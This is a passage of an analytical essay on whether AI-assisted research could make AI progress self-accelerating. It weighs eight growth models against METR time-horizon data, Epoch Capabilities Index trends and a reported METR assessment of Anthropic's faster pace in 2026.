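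The paper calls this extrapolation tentative. Going from a horizon of 16 hours to one of about 500 hours, or three months of work, takes five doublings. That would take 15 months at the recent pace but almost three years at the older pace of seven months per doubling. METR's standard horizon also requires success only half the time, so a 500-hour horizon wouldn't mean that a company could leave most of its projects to AI.

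The paper applies shrinking doubling times only to the period after AI has taken over all of the research. It averages Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, progress reaches ten times today's pace after about 17 months.

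With these numbers, infinitely many doublings take less than 19 months, so the tenfold speed-up comes shortly before the equation stops making sense. The result also depends on a λ above 1, which Ho and Whitfill themselves consider unrealistic. Halving both λ and β would leave r unchanged, but each doubling would take 87% as long as the last and the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months. The paper's figure also assumes that r stays constant and that no shortage of chips or data slows progress.

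## The models against observed progress

The eight approaches hold different things constant, so a year of fast AI progress can be strong evidence about one and almost none about another.

| Approach | What it keeps fixed | Threshold | Central estimate | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, from past growth | λ and β | r above 1 | 0.83 for chess; 0.96 or 1.89 for language models | Efficiency keeps its pace after research effort stops growing |
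| AI that does all the research (Forethought) | Chips | r above 1, counting labour's share as part of r | 1.2 | Software progress hardly speeds up when AI replaces the researchers |
| Computing power as a limit (Whitfill and Wu) | Chips | σ of at least 1, and a high enough r | σ of 2.58 or −0.10 | Teams with few chips discover as much as teams with many |
| Generation time (Ord) | The shortest possible round | For a singularity, rounds whose lengths have a finite sum | None | Rounds keep getting shorter without levelling off |
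| Apple-picking (Cunningham and Shetty) | The reach of each generation of agents | g · f above 1 | None | Extra spending on one agent keeps paying off as well as extra spending on people |
| Feedback loops (Cunningham and colleagues) | Chips and staff | 15% more research effort per ECI point | 9% | Progress speeds up on fixed inputs although the effect per point is below the threshold |
| Capability and efficiency (Tadepalli) | Chips and staff | Both returns above 1 | 1.07 for efficiency, 3.45 for capability | Progress keeps accelerating although AI never learns some essential tasks |
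| Shrinking doubling times (AI Futures Project) | The ratio of each doubling time to the last | A ratio below 1 | 0.92 | Long horizons take as much extra effective compute to double as short ones |

Some of the disagreement is only about definitions. Forethought's r of 1.2 includes labour's half share of research, so it corresponds to a λ/β of 2.4, while Ho and Whitfill's 0.96 is λ/β itself. The term "intelligence explosion" also has two meanings. Cunningham and colleagues use it for capability that becomes infinite in finite time, which Ord considers very unlikely. Eth and Davidson use it for software progress that keeps speeding up on a fixed stock of chips, which Ord accepts could happen for a while.

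Several of the central estimates are close to 1, but they aren't independent. Ho and Whitfill's 0.96, the return of 1 in the feedback-loop model and part of Tadepalli's 1.07 all rely on the finding that efficiency tripled each year up to 2023. An error in that figure would affect all of them.

The substantive disagreements are about how research works. Forethought assumes that a very large amount of AI labour can partly make up for scarce chips, whereas one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates implies that it can't. Jones's equation lets many weak researchers replace a strong one, while Tadepalli and the apple-picking model restrict this in different ways. The AI Futures Project thinks that longer tasks may get easier to master, which would make the time horizon grow faster even if AI contributed nothing to research.

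### METR's time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon. For each AI model, METR fitted a curve relating the chance of success on 170 tasks to the time skilled people needed for them. The time horizon is the task time at which the curve crosses 50%. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) enlarged the collection to 228 tasks and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. The table shows five of these models' horizons beside their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI's summer 2026 data. Confidence intervals are in brackets.

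| Model | Release | 50% time horizon in minutes | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) | 126.2 (120.8 to 130.1) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 (32 to 106) | 141.8 (139.7 to 143.1) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 (74 to 201) | 147.1 (145.3 to 148.5) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 (117 to 480) | 150 (fixes the scale) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 (170 to 729) | 150.0 (148.0 to 152.7) |

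ECI scores and horizons mostly rise together, but GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 have the same ECI score even though Opus 4.5's horizon is 50% longer. The interval for Opus 4.5's horizon spans more than two doublings, so chance could easily explain why its horizon is longer than GPT-5's.

METR's doubling time depends on the starting date and on the tasks:

| Models released since | Doubling time with the original tasks | Doubling time with the enlarged set |
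|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The 2019 figures agree partly because METR reused its old estimates for models released before 2023. Changing the tasks and testing software shortened the estimated doubling time for the period since 2024 by almost a fifth, though the AI systems were the same. METR attributes most such changes to the tasks and to chance.

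In March 2026, METR corrected an error in its curve fitting, which lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12. A uniform 20% cut would remove about a third of a doubling, so the correction matters more for a forecast that starts from the latest model than for the trend over several years.

The larger problem is a shortage of long tasks. Only 31 tasks in the enlarged set take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest. When a model completes nearly every task, there are few failures to fit the curve to, so the point where the curve crosses 50% depends on a handful of tasks. METR's progress report of February 2026 already described the set as nearly saturated. In May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview,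 METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* began to warn that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR has also compared its exponential trend with a hyperbola, a curve that becomes infinite at a definite date. The exponential fitted much better for models released from early 2019 to March 2025. This is evidence against doubling times shrinking sharply over those six years, but the comparison includes very little of the faster period.

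### Is each doubling equally hard?

Some of the recent speed of progress may come from the tasks used to measure it. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data for 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. He found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, while outside this range difficulty rose almost steadily. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

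Between the GPT-4 version of November 2023, which had a horizon of 3.6 minutes, and Opus 4.5 two years later, the horizon doubled about 6.5 times, or once every 116 days. About three of those doublings came while the horizon was below 30 minutes. If those three had required no progress, the rest would have taken about 220 days each, which is no faster than the trend since 2019.

That is an extreme case, and it can't explain the fast doublings of 2025, which happened well past the easy stretch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had a horizon of an hour, and from there to Opus 4.5 the horizon doubled about every 113 days. Fithian's result does weaken one argument for shrinking doubling times, because a fit that treats all doublings as equally hard will show acceleration whenever models cross an easy stretch. Beyond 30 minutes, he finds no general tendency for doublings to get easier, but METR's tasks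 are far shorter than the tasks of months and years that matter most to the AI Futures Project.

Even within the range of METR's tasks, a horizon isn't a clean boundary between what AI can and can't do. METR put GPT-5's horizon at a little over two hours. Of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Although Tadepalli treats the horizon as a clean boundary, his figure for the share of work automated could still be right on average. But the failures below the horizon may be concentrated in a kind of work that research can't do without.

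METR has since tried to measure such work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, is an updated assessment of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

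### A steady climb on the ECI

The ECI shows one clear change of pace, in April 2024. Epoch AI finds that the best models gained about 8 points a year before then and about 15 a year afterwards. Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up, by 40%, about half a year later. If the acceleration had fed on itself, the yearly ECI gain should have kept rising after 2024.

The rate of progress hasn't clearly changed. In Epoch AI's data, the highest score rose from 136.6 for o1-mini in September 2024 to 150 for GPT-5 eleven months later, and to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 ten months after that. This is just under 15 points a year in both periods. Epoch AI's trend line gives 14, and the rate since GPT-5 is up to 16 if later releases are included.

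A different choice of models suggests a slight acceleration. The gain was 12.6 points a year from o1 in December 2024 to GPT-5.2 Pro a year later, and 15 points a year from there to Fable 5. Fable 5's score alone is uncertain by about three points, so the increase may not be real. The pace at the frontier could have risen by a fifth between 2025 and mid-2026 without showing clearly in these data, but it probably did not double.

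### What changed in 2024?

The most popular explanation is the extra reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has since advanced by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this training.

But the two rates partly reflect different periods, since Epoch AI's series of record-setting models without reasoning runs from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. In that series, GPT-4o came 14 months after GPT-4 and scored 2.6 points higher, while GPT-4.5 came nine and a half months after GPT-4o and scored another 8.8 points higher. Progress therefore seems to have sped up even among models without reasoning, starting some months before the first reasoning model appeared. The timing is only approximate because the scores for 2023 and 2024 are uncertain by several points.

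More computing power and staff contributed to progress, but they explain the 2024 acceleration less well, because steady growth in training compute, staff and chips would produce a steady trend. Companies may have changed how they used their computing power. If Kokotajlo is right that the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, progress should slow once this kind of training takes up a large share of the budget. The ECI shows no such slowdown so far.

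AI's help with research is the least likely explanation for the ECI's faster rise from April 2024. Anthropic released Claude Code ten months later, in February 2025. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish their tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had saved them time. The tools have changed enormously since then, but the trial is still good evidence about the period just after the ECI began to rise faster, when AI would already have had to be speeding up research substantially for this explanation to hold.

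### Why a faster pace doesn't reveal its cause

No leading laboratory has kept its outside inputs constant, so the record contains no direct test of self-sustaining acceleration. Every point in METR's and Epoch AI's data comes from a period when companies had more chips and more people than the year before.

Growing inputs also make weak feedback look powerful. Suppose outside inputs alone make research effort grow at a rate g, and write s for r · u · v, the strength of the core feedback loop, which has to exceed 1 for self-sustaining acceleration. If s is below 1, efficiency settles at a growth rate of

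g_A = r · g / (1 − s)

A loop with a strength of 0.5 therefore doubles the long-run pace of progress, and one with a strength of 0.6 (9% divided by 15%) makes it 2.5 times as fast. In both cases the acceleration would end, and progress would slow if the company stopped adding chips and staff.

The next table gives four hypothetical ways the pace of efficiency growth could double. In all four, λ and β are 0.5. Outside effort triples each year unless otherwise noted.

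| What changes | When the pace is about twice the old one | Pace one year later | Long-run pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes research effort four times as large, once | Immediately | 1.4 times the old | Same as before |
| Outside effort starts to grow ninefold a year | After 3 years | 2 times | 2 times |
| A feedback loop of strength 0.6 begins | After 3 years | 2.1 times | 2.5 times |
| A feedback loop of strength 1.2 begins | After 1 year | 5 times | Infinite after 3.3 years |

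Someone who measured the pace only at the point when it had doubled couldn't tell which of these was happening. A year later, the one-off improvement and the strongest loop would be easy to recognise. Faster hiring and a loop of strength 0.6 would still look almost the same, and only data on the company's inputs could tell them apart.

### Anthropic's pace since October 2025

The best direct evidence of feedback comes from an investigation of Anthropic that METR published on 5 November 2026. From mid-August to late October, METR worked with the company, interviewed its staff and had access to information on training, computing power and unreleased models. The main result, as summarised in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), is that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR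 thinks the true factor could be between 1.3 and 3. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the factor was 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it considers that number very uncertain. Researchers still direct the work and mostly use AI as an assistant. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

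Anthropic's estimates had been rising towards this figure. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 about six weeks earlier, and the one for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's figure is higher partly because it includes models that Anthropic hadn't released. Mowshowitz also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks that Anthropic has already crossed its own safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

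Public data provide a rough check. On Epoch AI's index, Anthropic's best score rose by 12.9 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. From then to Fable 5 in June 2026 it rose by 22.4 points a year, 1.7 times as fast. If the second period instead ends with Opus 4.8, released 12 days before Fable 5, the rise is only 1.3 times as fast. Most of the visible acceleration is therefore a single jump, which fits Mowshowitz's description of a step in the public data at the Mythos generation.

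Anthropic was also catching up. Sonnet 4.5 scored three points less than GPT-5, whereas Fable 5 scored slightly more than any earlier model, so about a fifth of the gain only closed that gap. Catching up is usually easier than advancing the frontier, so one company can double its pace without the whole field doing so. The frontier advanced at almost the same pace during these months as before.

The unreleased models could change this comparison. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three of them, one in July, one in August to September, and one in September to October. The company was therefore ahead of its public releases, but adding these models to a trend is fair only if older models are treated the same way. For example, dating the new models by the end of training and the old ones by release could shorten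 a year of progress to ten months, raising the measured pace by a fifth.

If the internal lead is real, public scores should soon rise faster too. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November. It scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a programming benchmark, compared with 56.3% for Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. A gain on one benchmark doesn't give a doubling time, so it will take several more ECI scores to tell whether public progress has sped up.

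Readers can't fully check METR's conclusions. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. METR also warns that the index consists of tasks whose results are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. But automating more of the research could raise the pace further.

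### Does a doubled pace mean the loop is strong enough?

A rough calculation suggests that AI about doubled the pace of Anthropic's software progress. It assumes that software and training compute each contributed half of Anthropic's earlier progress, and that compute went on contributing as much as before. For total progress to become 1.9 times as fast, software progress must have become 2.8 times as fast. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, software progress would have reached only about 1.4 times its old pace without AI, which is half the pace it reached with AI.

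With a λ of 0.5, doubling that pace takes four times the research effort. Fable 5 scores about 21 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so if AI's contribution started from nothing with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each point raised effort by about 7%. With a λ of 1, each point would have raised it by about 3.5%. Anthropic's newest internal models are probably better than Fable 5, which would make both percentages smaller.

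Both are well below the threshold of 15% per point, although 7% would be about enough if efficiency were growing tenfold a year. They are also averages, and the last few points may have added much more than the first. METR's finding is therefore compatible both with a loop that multiplies the effect of growing inputs and would fade without them, and with one that has recently become strong enough to keep going by itself.

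### Surveys and delegated work

Self-reported gains are much larger than the measured change in pace. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees who used the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, with Mythos 5, their estimate was half that. METR's survey of technical workers earlier in 2026 found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times.

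METR regards the Slack answers as very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. The 2025 trial also showed that developers can be wrong even about whether AI saves them time. Still, the gap between 12 and 2 is roughly what several models would predict. If labour has a third of the weight in research effort and λ is 0.5, a twelvefold gain in labour makes software progress only about 1.5 times faster.

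The AI Futures Project's method based on coding uplift would be less accurate if it used these polls without adjustment. An uplift of 12 is more than halfway to the 20 that Kokotajlo associates with an automated coder, but Anthropic's researchers still direct the work themselves.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, takes the opposite view to Mowshowitz in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He argues from data that OpenAI and Google have published about how their own staff use AI. On real research tasks, he finds, AI handles much shorter pieces of work than METR's horizons or AI 2027 suggest. OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict, so the gap widened.

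His claim about the level is convincing. METR itself says that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results are substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when it is scored automatically. The weak results on METR's new judgement tasks also support his claim.

The claim about growth is less secure. It is based on four months at one company, where staff choose which tasks to hand over. If they give better models harder work, the success rate may stay low even though the models have improved a lot. The success rate could also overstate progress if staff learn to avoid tasks at which AI fails. METR's fixed set of tasks doesn't have this problem, but its tasks are less realistic.

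Naam and METR may also both be right. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable detail, while the doubled pace METR describes concerns only Anthropic and well-defined tasks. AI could improve quickly at work that computers can check and slowly at the rest of research. Cunningham and colleagues consider this kind of narrow acceleration plausible.

Mowshowitz puts progress several months ahead of AI 2027, while Naam finds it far behind, because they measure different things. Mowshowitz compares how much AI speeds up research, and Naam compares how long a piece of real work AI can finish. Both can be right, since a scenario can underestimate the speedup while overestimating the length of work AI can complete.

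### Which models fit?

Jones's equation with growing inputs fits the ECI since 2024 well, even without feedback from AI. It doesn't explain the change of pace in 2024, which looks more like the result of a new source of progress than a gradual change in r. It can account for the acceleration at Anthropic only if AI counts as research effort.

Once it does, the feedback-loop model fits both findings. The loop would have been too weak to notice in 2024 and strong enough by October 2026 to change one company's pace. This fit is a weak test of the model, because the model can fit almost any history if the effect of each ECI point is allowed to rise over time.

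The strictest version of the computing bottleneck fits observed progress badly. If labour added nothing without more near-frontier experiments, AI assistants shouldn't have doubled Anthropic's software progress while training compute grew at its usual rate. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months, although it changed its mind about this several times and has little confidence in the conclusion. A milder bottleneck is still quite possible, because computing power for experiments and for running AI researchers may have grown faster than computing power for training, and AI may have found ways to learn more from each experiment.

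The step at the Mythos generation looks like one of the jumps that the apple-picking model predicts. But three more internal models followed within months, so a series of jumps may already look like continuous acceleration. To tell the two apart, Anthropic would have to keep using one model long enough to see whether its contributions dwindled.

For Tadepalli's model, the results on judgement tasks matter more than the doubled pace. They suggest that AI still lacks some skills that research needs, which is consistent with people continuing to direct the work at Anthropic. They don't show how quickly the share of research that AI can't do is shrinking. A second round of METR's tests on the same tasks would be better evidence about the capability condition than a longer horizon on programming tasks.

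The evidence for shrinking doubling times is mixed. The doubling time of METR's time horizon has fallen since 2019, but much of the change happened around 2024, when the ECI also sped up, and part of it may come from the easy stretch between horizons of two and 30 minutes. A single switch to a faster constant rate fits the data about as well as doubling times that shrink by 8% with each doubling. If the first doubling takes 113 days, four doublings take about 15 months at a constant rate and about 13 months if each is 8% shorter than the last. METR's intervals are wide enough to hide that difference. The difference would be clear after ten doublings, but by then the horizon would have grown from five hours to several thousand, far longer than any task METR has timed people on.

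Forethought's simulation and Ord's argument remain almost untested. No company has replaced all its researchers with AI, so nobody has observed the initial jump that Forethought's main result depends on. Anthropic's three training runs in about four months are not necessarily evidence of the short generation times that Ord wants companies to report, because runs can overlap and we can't tell from their completion dates how much each model helped to build the next.
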